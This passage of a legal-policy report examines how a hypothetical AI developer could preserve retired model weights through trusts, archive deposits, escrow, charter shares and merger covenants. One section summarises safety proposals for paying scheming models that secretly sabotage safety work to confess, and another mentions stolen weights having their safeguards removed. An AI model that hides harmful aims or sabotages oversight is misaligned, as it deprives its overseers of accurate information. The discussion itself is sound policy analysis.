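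The Cayman Islands offer a third version, the STAR trust, which Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025) traces to a 1997 Act. Under the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020), a STAR trust may serve people, purposes or both, and its purposes need not be charitable. At least one trustee must be a trust corporation. Only enforcers can sue, and Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024), which describes a case about one of these trusts, stresses that even a beneficiary has no standing to enforce it. If no suitable enforcer remains, the trustee has thirty days to apply to the court and commits an offence by knowingly failing to do so. New Cayman trusts can opt out of any limit on duration, according to Exploring Offshore Litigation's *Into Perpetuity* (2026). These are good rules, but Delaware provides most of what Harrow needs, and moving the models offshore would make it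 easy for Harrow's creditors to question its motives.

### Proposals to hold assets for AI systems

A model cannot be a beneficiary under present law. The New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111*, for example, follows the Code in defining a beneficiary as a person. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports, however, that some scholars, including Salib, would give AI systems some of the private rights that corporations have, including the right to own property, whether or not the systems are sentient.

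*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) is more cautious. It describes a man who wants his AI companion to look after someone he leaves behind. It finds the pet trust an imperfect fit because the pet is a beneficiary, while he wants the AI to be a caretaker. It also warns that an AI managing someone else's property can easily come to own property, and asks whether AI systems might together hold enough to influence markets. A trust over weights gives less cause for concern because the model would be the property held in trust, as a pet often is in a pet trust, and would not manage anything.

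The most developed proposals come from AI safety. A developer may want to offer a model that secretly has harmful aims a reward for admitting them or for no longer sabotaging safety work. But the model has little reason to believe that the developer will keep its promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a foundation whose trustees represent such models. The developer would donate money earmarked for one model, and the foundation would invest most of it until people could judge whether that model had kept its side of the deal. The researchers expect that legally binding the trustees to this mission will be hard, so they also want trustees who believe in it.

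*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* relies on more ordinary law. The developer makes its promises to a group of trusted people, who promise the AI that they will use their contractual rights on its behalf. The courts would then enforce contracts between humans, as they already do. Because most of the people suggested are US citizens, the proposal recommends adding others from several jurisdictions. Harrow could also choose enforcers from several jurisdictions.

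Developers have already piloted something simpler than a trust. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes how Greenblatt and Fish donated to a charity of Claude's "choosing". The paper suggests that Claude might have a steadier incentive to behave well if it could hold assets in its own name.

All these schemes concern money, and some of them work only if the model still exists when payment is due. Redwood Research suggests, for example, that the money could be used to run copies of the AI in a datacentre, which is impossible if someone has deleted the weights. So a developer that wants to make such deals has a practical reason to secure the weights first. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that developers can credibly promise some models very small payments, perhaps 10 cents a day, because the payments are cheap and a developer can build up a record of making them.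 Storing a copy is similarly cheap, but Harrow's record of paying would be little evidence of what will happen after Harrow fails, so a model would have to rely on the trustee after that point.

Harrow should keep any fund for carrying out a model's own wishes in a separate trust. A court might not regard that purpose as charitable, and including it in the archive's trust could weaken the archive's claim to be for education and science.

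### When a model can no longer run

A trust meant to last for ever will eventually meet circumstances its settlor did not foresee. Courts deal with this through cy pres, a power to redirect a trust to a purpose close to the original. The Utah Code (2026) follows the Uniform Trust Code on cy pres. If a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful, the trust does not fail and the property does not return to the settlor. The court may apply the property in another way consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes.

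Suppose that by 2060 the processors Harrow used have disappeared. Other computers could still run the models, perhaps slowly, if the code for running them survived. If the trustee had lost that code, or nobody could make it work, the outcome would depend on how Harrow had worded the trust's purpose. A trust "to keep the models available for public use" would have failed. A court could reasonably give its money to a computing museum and let the trustee stop storing the files, because cy pres protects the charitable purpose, and protects the property only while it serves that purpose. A trust "to preserve the weights for study, whether or not anyone can run them" would still be achieving its purpose, because researchers could examine the numbers directly and someone might later reconstruct the code.

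Careful wording offers only limited protection under the Uniform Trust Code, because the settlor cannot remove the court's power to modify the trust. A judge might still find it wasteful to store files that nobody had opened for forty years. Delaware gives judges less discretion. Its Court of Chancery can change the purpose of a charitable or purpose trust only if that purpose has become unlawful or the trust would otherwise serve no purpose.

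Delaware law also keeps the property from going back to the settlor, unless the trust document provides otherwise. Harrow should keep this default, because a later owner who stood to recover the weights would have a reason to want the trust to fail. If a new law required deleting one dangerous model, the trustee would have to obey it, but the trust would continue with the other nine.

### Harrow's trust

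Harrow's best option is to place a second copy of each retired model with an independent trustee in Delaware, under a trust whose stated purposes are education and science. The trustee receives two sets of encrypted drives, the code needed to run the models, a written description of how they work, the licence, and money to invest to pay for storage. The trustee and two enforcers each hold a share of the decryption key, and any two of them can recover it. They can do this without Harrow, which may no longer exist when they need the key.

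The document allows supervised research and gives Harrow no power to revoke the trust, amend it or take anything back. If a court finds that the trust is not charitable, it continues as a purpose trust. The rule on destroying a model is the same as in the weights easement, except that both enforcers must agree that the model has become too dangerous.

Each enforcer names a successor on taking office, because otherwise someone would have to go to court to fill a vacancy. A Delaware law of July 2026, described in Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), lets beneficiaries fill vacant offices when the trust document has no method that works, but Harrow's trust has no beneficiaries.

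Harrow's lender must release its security over the copies before Harrow hands them to the trustee, or that security could still apply to them afterwards. This is a modest request, because the lender keeps its security over Harrow's originals and newest model. The lender would probably worry most about theft and insist on inspecting the trustee's arrangements.

If Harrow's buyer then buys the shares, it will control the settlor, which can sue to enforce the trust but cannot change it. An asset sale or a liquidation would not affect the trustee's copies, and the trust has its own money to store them. The trustee may be the weak point. A trust company knows how to manage money but probably has no experience of keeping 20 terabytes readable and secure for decades, so it would have to hire someone who has.

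## Depositing a copy with an archive or escrow agent

Archives already do the work that a trust company would have to hire someone to do. Harrow could therefore sign a deposit agreement directly with an archive. In this kind of contract, an archive or agent agrees to hold a copy of the models, and the terms set out who may use it and when.

A deposit works without any action by Harrow's successors, because the deposited copy survives even if a buyer deletes the originals. An easement is less reliable, since a careless owner can delete the last copy before anyone sues.

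### Gift, loan or escrow

With an **outright gift**, the archive owns the drives. When the British department store chain Debenhams failed, its administrators, the insolvency specialists running the company, signed a deed of gift that transferred ownership of its records to City of Westminster Archives (Turner and Wiltshire, 2026, *Saving the Debenhams Archive*). A donor cannot take back a completed gift, although creditors can sometimes undo one that an insolvent company made. For a gift of weights, Harrow must also license the trade secrets on the drives, as it would for a trustee. An archive may dispose of parts of a collection it owns when space or money runs short, so the deed should require it to offer the files to another archive first.

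Archives also accept records on **loan**, looking after them while the company remains the owner. Harrow's lawyers would probably prefer this, because Harrow could ask for the files back. But in bankruptcy that right passes to the estate, and a Chapter 7 trustee could recall the drives and sell them to someone who wipes them. A loan protects the models against a fire at Harrow, but like the pledge, it lasts only as long as the owner wants it to.

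In **escrow**, an agent holds something for two parties and hands it over when a stated event occurs. Software customers use escrow for source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Suppose a hospital depends on a small company's scheduling program but has only the version that computers run, which its engineers cannot easily repair. The company deposits the source code with an agent and updates the deposit with each new version. All three sign an agreement listing the release events, such as the company closing down or no longer fixing faults. If the hospital thinks one of these has happened, it notifies the agent, who notifies the company and gives it some days to object. If the company does not object, the agent releases the code, and the hospital may use it to maintain its own system. If the company objects, the agent normally waits for an arbitrator or a court to decide.

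An escrow deposit may turn out on release to lack a vital component, so careful customers pay the agent to check it beforehand by building the program from it. The agent may also return or destroy the deposit if the customer stops paying its fees. Escrow therefore depends on a customer who keeps paying and is there to collect the deposit, and Harrow's old models have no such customer.

Harrow would do best to combine a gift with escrow. From the first day, the archive would own drives containing an encrypted copy of the weights, and an escrow agent would hold only the decryption key, which is a few dozen characters long. Nobody would then need to move 20 terabytes while Harrow was collapsing.

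### How section 365(n) protects a licensee

The archive will need its licence most if Harrow goes bankrupt. Courts typically treat a licence as a contract that a bankrupt licensor may continue or reject, and licensees worried that rejection would cost them their rights (Cooley, *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy*, 2009). Congress responded by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code through *Public Law 100-506* (1988).

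Suppose Harrow files for Chapter 11 in March and takes until June to decide which contracts to keep. If the archive sends a written request in the meantime, Harrow must either perform the licence or hand over whatever copy the archive is entitled to under the licence. Harrow also must not interfere with the archive's rights, including any right to obtain a copy "from another entity", such as an escrow agent.

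When Harrow rejects the licence in June, the archive can treat the licence as ended and claim damages, but it has lost no money and Harrow has little to pay with. Alternatively, the archive can keep its rights as they stood immediately before the filing, for the full term of the licence and any extension it can claim as of right.

An archive that keeps its rights must continue paying any royalties. It also gives up the right to deduct from those payments what Harrow owes it, along with certain claims that would rank ahead of ordinary debts. A paid-up licence has no royalties, so the archive would give up almost nothing.

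The archive can then ask in writing for a copy that Harrow still holds, which the Act calls an "embodiment" of the intellectual property. Harrow must supply it only if the licence or a supplementary agreement provides for one. If neither does, the archive could have the right to use the files without having a copy of them.

Section 365(n) has other limits. The archive cannot make Harrow perform its remaining promises, such as helping to install the models. It also gains no rights in anything Harrow creates after the filing, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. The protection may also be unavailable abroad. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Monetization of Intellectual Property in Bankruptcy and Restructuring* (2022) notes that Canada has similar legislation but many countries do not.

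### Whether weights count as intellectual property

Section 365(n) covers only what the Code defines as intellectual property. The definition lists trade secrets, patent-protected inventions and designs, patent applications, plant varieties, copyright works and computer chip layouts, each only to the extent that some other law protects it. Since copyright in weights is doubtful, the archive would have to rely on trade secrecy, which means showing that the weights are still valuable because they are secret.

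Harrow's newest model passes the test easily because rivals would pay a great deal for it and Harrow guards it closely. A retired model is a harder case. If it is seven years old and anyone can download a better one, the bankruptcy trustee could argue that its secrecy no longer has any value. The archive could answer that the old weights still reveal how Harrow built its later models, which is convincing for the first few years after retirement but less so over time. Section 365(n) may therefore give the weakest protection to the old models that most interest historians.

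The trustee might also argue that the weights are mere data. The American Bankruptcy Institute says the definition omits data unless copyright or another form of intellectual property covers it. Data can be a trade secret, however, so this objection again depends on the weights' value. No court has settled the matter. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) finds virtually no bankruptcy cases that offer guidance on AI assets, and no reason to expect bankruptcy courts to define intellectual property more broadly than other federal courts do.

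For licensed material that may fall outside the definition, the American Bankruptcy Institute suggests writing the section's core provisions into the contract. Harrow should do this, and the archive could also rely on the Supreme Court's ruling in *Tempnology* that rejecting a contract does not cancel rights already granted. But the best precaution is to give the archive the files and every permission it needs before Harrow gets into difficulty, so that it won't need anything from Harrow in bankruptcy.

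### A licence from Harrow to an archive

The main terms might read as follows:

1. Harrow gives the archive the drives and a permanent, paid-up licence to use its trade secrets, and any copyright it has, in the ten retired models. The licence begins on signing, and Harrow cannot revoke it.
2. Harrow delivers two encrypted copies of each model, with the code and written instructions needed to run it. It delivers each later model in the same form on the day the model goes on sale, and the licence covers that model from then on.
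3. The archive keeps the copies offline at two sites and moves them to new drives at least every five years. It may copy the files for this purpose.
4. Before the archive seals the drives, an engineer whom both sides trust decrypts a copy at Harrow's offices, runs each model on a hundred set questions and compares the answers with those of Harrow's original. Each year after that, the archive proves that the encrypted files are intact, using the random-string test from the weights easement.
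5. Until release, the archive does not decrypt the files or run the models, and does not let anyone else do so.
6. Release of a retired model occurs if its owner agrees, dissolves, deletes its own last copy, or fails for 90 days to answer a written request to confirm that it still has one. Otherwise, release occurs 25 years after the model's retirement.
7. After release, the archive may let researchers study the model on its own machines under supervision. It does not publish the weights.
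8. The archive suspends any access or transfer that the law forbids, but keeps the files. It destroys a model only on the grounds set out in the weights easement.
9. An archive that can no longer continue passes the drives and the licence to another archive that accepts these terms.
10. The parties intend section 365(n) to apply, and the agreement with the key's holder is supplementary to this licence. If the section does not apply, the archive has the same rights under the contract.

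The first and fifth terms give the archive an immediate right to run the models but postpone when it can use that right. If the right arose only on release, a trustee could argue that the archive did not yet have it when Harrow filed, and section 365(n) preserves rights only as they existed at that time.

Bankruptcy is deliberately excluded from the release events because American courts often refuse to enforce a clause that takes away a company's rights merely because it has filed for bankruptcy, and because a company in Chapter 11 may still be looking after its models well. The 90-day rule covers the case where Harrow is still on the state's register but has nobody left to answer letters.

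The 25-year limit has a precedent in Finland. Kirsch (2009), in *Paths Toward a Public Interest in Private Records*, describes a central archive for business records that has existed under a public law since 1981. Companies deposit records there voluntarily, and the archive seals them for 10 to 25 years, or 60 if they raise privacy concerns.

On the tenth term, Adams Drafting's *Licenses and Bankruptcy* says that a licensee can claim the protection of section 365(n) even if the licence doesn't mention it, but recommends mentioning it. The term's reference to the key's holder is useful because a key is not obviously an "embodiment" of a trade secret, and a court is more likely to treat the key as part of the copy if the parties do so in the contract.

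Harrow's lender would have to release its security over the copies, as it would for a trust.

### Rescues after the company has failed

Harrow may put all this off until it is too late. Archivists have sometimes saved a company's records after it collapsed, and one of those rescues closely resembles the one Harrow's models would need.

Brobeck, Phleger & Harrison, a San Francisco law firm that represented thousands of technology companies, dissolved in February 2003 with debts of around $100 million. A contractor copied its entire computer network so that former partners and clients could retrieve their files. Kirsch, a business historian, wanted to preserve that copy as a record of the internet boom. *The Record of Business and the Future of Business History* (Kirsch, 2009) explains that this was difficult because the clients' right to confidentiality continued after the firm dissolved,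 and many of the clients had themselves gone out of business and could not consent.

On 9 August 2006 bankruptcy judge Dennis Montali authorised a closed archive. The project team had to notify the clients, who could withdraw their files at any time. The archive would destroy certain categories of record and keep the rest under strict limits. The team posted about 11,000 notices, and more than 3,400 came back as undeliverable. 367 clients opted out, which removed about 12% of the files. Kirsch estimates that under an opt-in rule the archive would have had open access to the records of fewer than fifteen clients.

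The plan for research resembled the seventh term of Harrow's licence. Approved scholars would sign non-disclosure agreements and work on site, on computers with no network connection. Archivists would log the scholars' searches and let only redacted or aggregated data leave the room. The digital collection was between 2.5 and 4 terabytes, no larger than two of Harrow's models. The paper version filled 200,000 boxes and cost $30,000 a month to store, according to the Library of Congress's *David Kirsch*.

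Brobeck shows that a bankruptcy court can approve a sealed archive of confidential files, but the trustee in that case supported the plan, so it doesn't show that a court would impose one on an unwilling trustee. Hinshaw's *Bankruptcy Court Authorizes Destruction of Client Files* describes a case in the same judicial district in which the trustee of another failed law firm asked to destroy unclaimed client files after giving notice, and the court agreed. In both cases the court approved what the trustee wanted, so an archive needs the trustee's support first. That support would be harder to get for weights, because a competitor might pay something for Harrow's old models, whereas old client files are mainly a burden to an estate.

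Archives can also become too cautious to be useful. Kirsch's separate collection of business plans was open to the public from 2002 until late 2007, when a company whose plan had spread to other websites threatened to sue. The university's lawyers recommended limiting access, and only approved researchers have been able to use the records since. Harrow's licence should state what research the archive may allow, so that a later owner cannot close the collection by threatening to sue.

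British archivists have had a Crisis Management Team for Business Archives since 2009. According to The National Archives' *Business archives at risk*, when a company fails, the team chooses one of its members to advise the business and to negotiate with the administrators and possible new homes for the records. The team charges nothing and had handled 100 cases by 2017, though The Conversation's *Why historians are fighting to save Thomas Cook's enormous archive* notes that it could not save every archive.

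The team's best-known success came after the travel company Thomas Cook collapsed in September 2019. The company's archive dated back to its foundation in 1841 and took up more than 300 metres of shelving at its head office. Managing Business Archives' *Saved for the nation* recounts how researchers protested on social media and the archivists turned their messages into a single argument for keeping the collection together. They presented it to the Official Receiver, who was acting as liquidator, and to the insolvency firms handling the closure. Archives had until 22 November to bid for the collection. On 28 November the record office for Leicestershire, Leicester and Rutland learned that it had won. It had three weeks to move the collection before Thomas Cook had to leave the building. The liquidator sold six valuable artefacts separately.

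Those six sales are a warning for Harrow, since a liquidator may be generous with records that nobody wants to buy but much less generous with anything that would sell. Debenhams went into administration in 2020, and its collection didn't reach its permanent home until 2025. Paper can wait in a regional office for several years, but a cloud provider would have deleted Harrow's files long before then. The crisis team also knew what to look for at Debenhams' head office and could ask the remaining staff to set records aside. At Harrow, the last engineer who knew the passwords might have left before any archivist heard of the bankruptcy.

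### Another copy to steal

The main objection to depositing a copy is that it gives thieves another target. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, can remove its safeguards and can copy it without limit, and Harrow can never get it back. A spy would probably find a county record office easier to break into than Harrow.

Encryption removes most of the risk of theft, because a thief who takes an encrypted drive can't read the weights without the key. The archive doesn't need the key to check the encrypted files for damage or copy them to new drives. If it keeps the drives in a vault with no network connection, hackers can't reach them remotely, so a thief would have to enter the building as well as get the key.

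A thief would then target the key, so Harrow should split it among three holders, as it would in a trust. These might be the escrow agent, a university and a law firm. In the standard method, Harrow would mark the key, as a number, on the vertical axis of a graph, draw a line through that mark at a random slope, and give each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can redraw the line and recover the key from where it meets the axis. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can meet the axis at any height. Real systems do the same with a special arithmetic on whole numbers. A thief would need the drives from the archive and points from two other institutions.

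Because the key is split, the archived copy will become permanently unreadable if two of the three holders lose their points. The holders should therefore confirm every year that they still have their points, and replace any holder that closes down. For models still in service, Harrow could use a curve that takes three points to determine, so that all three holders must cooperate to recover the key. This makes losing the key more likely, but that risk is acceptable while Harrow has its own working copies. When Harrow retires a model, it can issue new points, any two of which are enough to recover the key.

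Files that must last fifty years may outlast the encryption that protects them. The archive can add a newer layer of encryption over the old one, but this doesn't protect a copy stolen earlier. After release, researchers need the decrypted model, which makes the archive's own machines worth attacking.

The danger from theft depends on the model. If anyone can already download something equally capable, the theft of an old model adds little danger. A model with a rare ability to help design weapons stays dangerous for much longer, and Harrow could reasonably leave it out of the deposit. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose carefully which models to deposit, but only a weak reason to deposit none.

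Depositing a copy may create legal risk as well as a risk of theft. Kirsch argues that companies destroy old records on a fixed timetable because any surviving record might help someone sue them. A novelist suing Harrow, for example, might demand to test whether an archived model can reproduce her books. Kirsch wants Congress to let companies place records of public value in public custody and to protect those companies from the legal costs of having kept them. Without such a law, Harrow takes some risk by depositing a copy, but it would run most of that risk anyway by keeping its own copies, as it has pledged to do.

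### Export controls on weights

US export law covers software and technology as well as goods. Regulators have long treated sending software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. They have historically not counted remote use of a program on an American server if the foreign user could not download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. New rules in November 2026 narrowed that exception.

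The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule excluded open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, and set strict security conditions for storing the rest abroad. The government never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was removed on 19 November.

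As of December 2026, no export classification applies specifically to model weights. Harrow should ordinarily be able to give its drives to an American archive without a licence. A foreign archive needs more care, because general restrictions on embargoed countries and certain recipients still apply.

But the government can also restrict a single company's models by letter. It did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. The requirement covered releasing a model to a foreign person inside the United States (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off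 worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

If an American archive had held a readable copy of either model that month, it could have needed a licence to give a foreign archivist access. Encryption would have helped, because an archivist without the key receives nothing usable, but the department might not have accepted that argument. Harrow can prepare by choosing an American archive and American key holders, and the eighth term of the licence lets the archive suspend access without giving up the files. But if the archive and key holders are all American, one government could order every copy destroyed.

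### Finding an archive that will accept them

No archive appears to have announced that it accepts the closed weights of commercial AI models.

Commercial escrow agents could begin soonest, because weights are no harder for them to store than source code, but they will want a customer who keeps paying. University and national libraries are more likely to plan centuries ahead, but few have experience guarding something a foreign intelligence service might want to steal, and their insurers would certainly ask about it. Finland's business archive comes closest to the right kind of institution, because it has a basis in public law and long experience of keeping company records under seal. According to Kirsch, its weakness is that companies with something to hide do not take part.

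Harrow could deposit its oldest model first, so that the archive could practise the whole procedure on it, including a trial release. A mistake would do little harm because free models surpassed that model years ago.

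## Binding the company's owners and buyers by charter and contract

A deposited copy protects Harrow's models if Harrow collapses, but the board can also quickly drop the pledge while the company is healthy. A new chief executive may want to cut costs, or a new owner may worry that rivals could steal the old files. A solvent developer is more likely to abandon its pledge than to be liquidated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so failure is possible, but the company is in no immediate danger of it.

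Control can also shift without a sale. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, recount how OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Altman got the job back, and all but one of the original directors left.

The people who control a company can guard against both events. They can refuse a takeover or make keeping the weights a condition of it, and they can write the duty into documents that a later board cannot change on its own. They can do this without creating a new kind of property or entrusting a copy to an outsider.

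### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Suppose Harrow is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. Such a company is run for profit but has a public purpose written into its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a planned stock market listing, says that such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose covers the responsible development and "maintenance" of advanced AI, with humanity's long-term interests in view.

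A board could decide that "maintenance" includes looking after old models, as a supporter of preservation might argue, or just as easily that responsible maintenance means deleting an old model that thieves want. Delaware courts generally leave such decisions to directors who are properly informed and have no personal interest in the outcome. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the effect of the company's status as "legal latitude". The law therefore lets a board spend money on keeping weights but doesn't require it to.

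The public could not enforce such a duty either. Delaware law lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue over how directors balance competing interests, but directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public purpose. A historian who wanted Harrow's models kept could not sue. After a takeover, the only stockholder able to sue might be the buyer that ordered the deletion.

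Public benefit status is most useful during a sale. Directors who sell an ordinary Delaware company for cash must generally seek the best price reasonably available. Harrow's directors could also consider what each bidder would do with the retired models, and could more safely accept a slightly lower offer from a bidder that promised to keep them.

### Who could protect the weights at Anthropic

Two shares largely determine who runs Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which generally lets its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. Just before the listing, Anthropic plans to issue the only Class F share to a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share would carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

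These two shares are a strong defence against an unwelcome takeover. A bidder who bought every ordinary voting share would have 49.9% of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors. Since a Delaware merger ordinarily needs a stockholder vote, the founders could normally block one. But the defence depends on the founders staying at the company and agreeing with each other. If most founders cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the split among the public's shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date.

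The trust's majority gives it only indirect power. Anthropic denies it any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees could appoint directors who care about old models and remove directors who don't, but they could not order an engineer to keep a model's weights.

Others can also restrain the trust. One of its four directors is "designated", and when the trust chooses that director or removes them without cause, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to the employees, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, explains. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

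Even the trust's majority lasts only while its seats are filled. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, so in October three of the six directors were trust appointees. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) adds in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could normally break a tie under the charter then in force.

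That charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, or before a majority of its shares changed hands. This is a useful precedent because it suggests that a company can write rules about particular models into its charter. But the rule was too weak to ensure preservation. It gave the trust no veto and did not cover deletion, and a retired model might not be capable enough to qualify. In early October, loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the listing.

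### A share with one power

Harrow could go further and create a Class P share for a charity. The share would pay no dividends and carry no vote on ordinary business. The charter might read:

> Harrow shall keep two complete copies of each retired model. Neither Harrow nor any subsidiary shall, without the written consent of the Class P holder, destroy a required copy or transfer a retired model to anyone who has not signed the preservation terms. Harrow also shall not amend, remove or avoid this article by merger, conversion or otherwise.

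If a new chief executive wanted to delete the models, Harrow's lawyers would find this article and ask the charity for consent. If the board went ahead without consent, the charity could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for an injunction. Unlike the original pledge, the article would bind Harrow even if no one had given anything in return. Delaware keeps company charters on public file, so a bidder would know about the article before making an offer.

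Harrow might instead rely on a high voting threshold. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes one in an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. Changing the articles that protected the trust required the votes of 75% of the directors and a large majority of stockholders. From November 2025, the stockholder requirement was to be either 85% of the general voting power or separate majorities of up to 75% among the founders and investors.

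A supermajority threshold like this makes it hard for one faction to change the rules while ownership is divided. It gives no protection in a takeover, because a buyer with all of Harrow's ordinary shares holds all their votes. Supermajorities can also form for other reasons. Before its planned listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special share class for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Class P share protects the weights because a buyer cannot acquire it without the charity's agreement. Harrow should therefore make it non-transferable, except to another charity with the same purpose.

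The words "by merger, conversion or otherwise" close the most obvious loophole. If the article required consent only for amendments, the buyer could merge Harrow into an empty subsidiary whose charter had no such article. Harrow would cease to exist, and the merger agreement could turn the Class P share into a right to one dollar. The buyer would argue that nobody had amended the charter, and that argument might succeed because Delaware courts tend to read special stock rights narrowly. The reference to subsidiaries closes another loophole, in which Harrow moves the models into a new company and then sells that company.

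### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

A charter binds only the company that has it. When Harrow is about to be sold, its board can also demand a covenant, a promise in the merger agreement about what the buyer will do after the sale. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's obtained an ambitious covenant when Unilever bought it in 2000.

Under the terms Fried and Reiter describe, Unilever took control of Ben & Jerry's finance and operations but accepted a board on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage, and it entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction.

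For two decades, this arrangement worked without open conflict. According to the board, it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board objected to sales in the occupied territories. Unilever settled with the licensee in June 2022 by transferring the rights he needed to keep selling there indefinitely. The board sued on 5 July, after the transfer closed. That suit was settled in December with payments and other promises, but the licensee kept his rights.

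Fried and Reiter see this as a warning against self-appointed guardians. In their view, the guardians harmed Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of their own aims. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, and the directors would describe events differently. But Fried and Reiter argue persuasively that guardians with an open-ended mission are hard to hold to account. The parties disagreed even about whether the boycott fell within the company's social mission.

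A duty to keep ten files leaves much less to argue about, and an engineer can check whether the owner has kept them. The timing is a more worrying lesson for Harrow, because if Unilever had been deleting weights, a lawsuit filed afterwards would have been too late to save them.

Enforcers also need money that the buyer does not control. In 2022 Ben & Jerry's independent directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, accusing its trustees of resisting basic oversight. Unilever also moved the ice cream business into a separate company that year, and the directors complained that Unilever had refused to discuss how the move would affect their rights.

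### A covenant for Harrow's buyer

Harrow's merger agreement could include these terms:

1. The buyer's parent company promises to keep two complete copies of each retired model at separate sites, with the code needed to run it. The promise continues after the merger closes and extends to Harrow's newest model when the buyer retires it.
2. A named charity may enforce the promise in its own name. Harrow and the buyer cannot change it without the charity's written consent.
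3. The buyer gives the charity 60 days' notice before it destroys a required copy or transfers a model, including a transfer to another company in its group. It takes no irreversible step during that time or while a court is considering the charity's objection.
4. Before anyone else receives the models, the new holder signs the same terms directly with the charity. A seller that skips this step remains liable for whatever the new holder does.
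5. If the buyer or an unsigned holder destroys the last copy of a model in breach of these terms, the buyer pays the charity $2 million. The charity can still seek an order to prevent the loss.
6. At closing, the buyer pays the charity a fixed sum for monitoring and legal costs, which it cannot reclaim.

The parent company has to sign because the company that formally merges with Harrow may be a shell with no assets. The second term matters just as much because merger agreements usually exclude claims by outsiders. After the deal, Harrow belongs to the buyer, and its former shareholders have their money and little reason to care. Without the charity, there might be nobody both able and willing to sue. The covenant also avoids the weakness of a promise given for nothing in return, because the buyer makes it in exchange for the company.

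Agreed damages are harder to draft. American courts enforce a sum that reasonably estimates the loss but not a penalty, and a charity does not lose profits when a model disappears. Harrow could base the figure on what the charity would spend collecting the model's surviving outputs, records and former users' accounts for researchers. That might justify $2 million, but probably not a sum large enough to deter every buyer. The charity therefore needs the notice period and the right to an injunction more than the damages.

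### When someone takes over Harrow

In a share purchase, the buyer acquires all of Harrow's ordinary shares and appoints a new board. The charity keeps the Class P share, and the company's charter still forbids deletion under the new board. The charter works best in this case because the buyer does not have to promise anything.

A merger that would remove the article needs the charity's consent. The charity can give it in return for the buyer signing the covenant, so the veto makes the buyer much more likely to sign. But the charity could also abuse the veto when a multibillion-dollar deal is waiting, by demanding a large donation or using its position to campaign about something else. Harrow can limit this danger by attaching the covenant to the charter and requiring the charity to consent to any merger whose buyer signs it. The charity would then decide only whether the buyer had accepted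 the standard terms.

A bidder might still want to be free to destroy a model that becomes dangerous. Harrow can offer the same exception as in the weights easement. A bidder that rejects even this is probably planning to delete the models, and Harrow's directors should know that before they compare prices.

### When the buyer takes only some assets

If Harrow's buyer takes only the newest model, the charter still forbids Harrow from deleting the other ten, but Harrow can no longer pay to store them. The files can then be lost even if the charity wins an injunction. Harrow should therefore use its bargaining power before the sale to require the buyer, as part of the price, to pay for an archive to keep a copy of all ten models.

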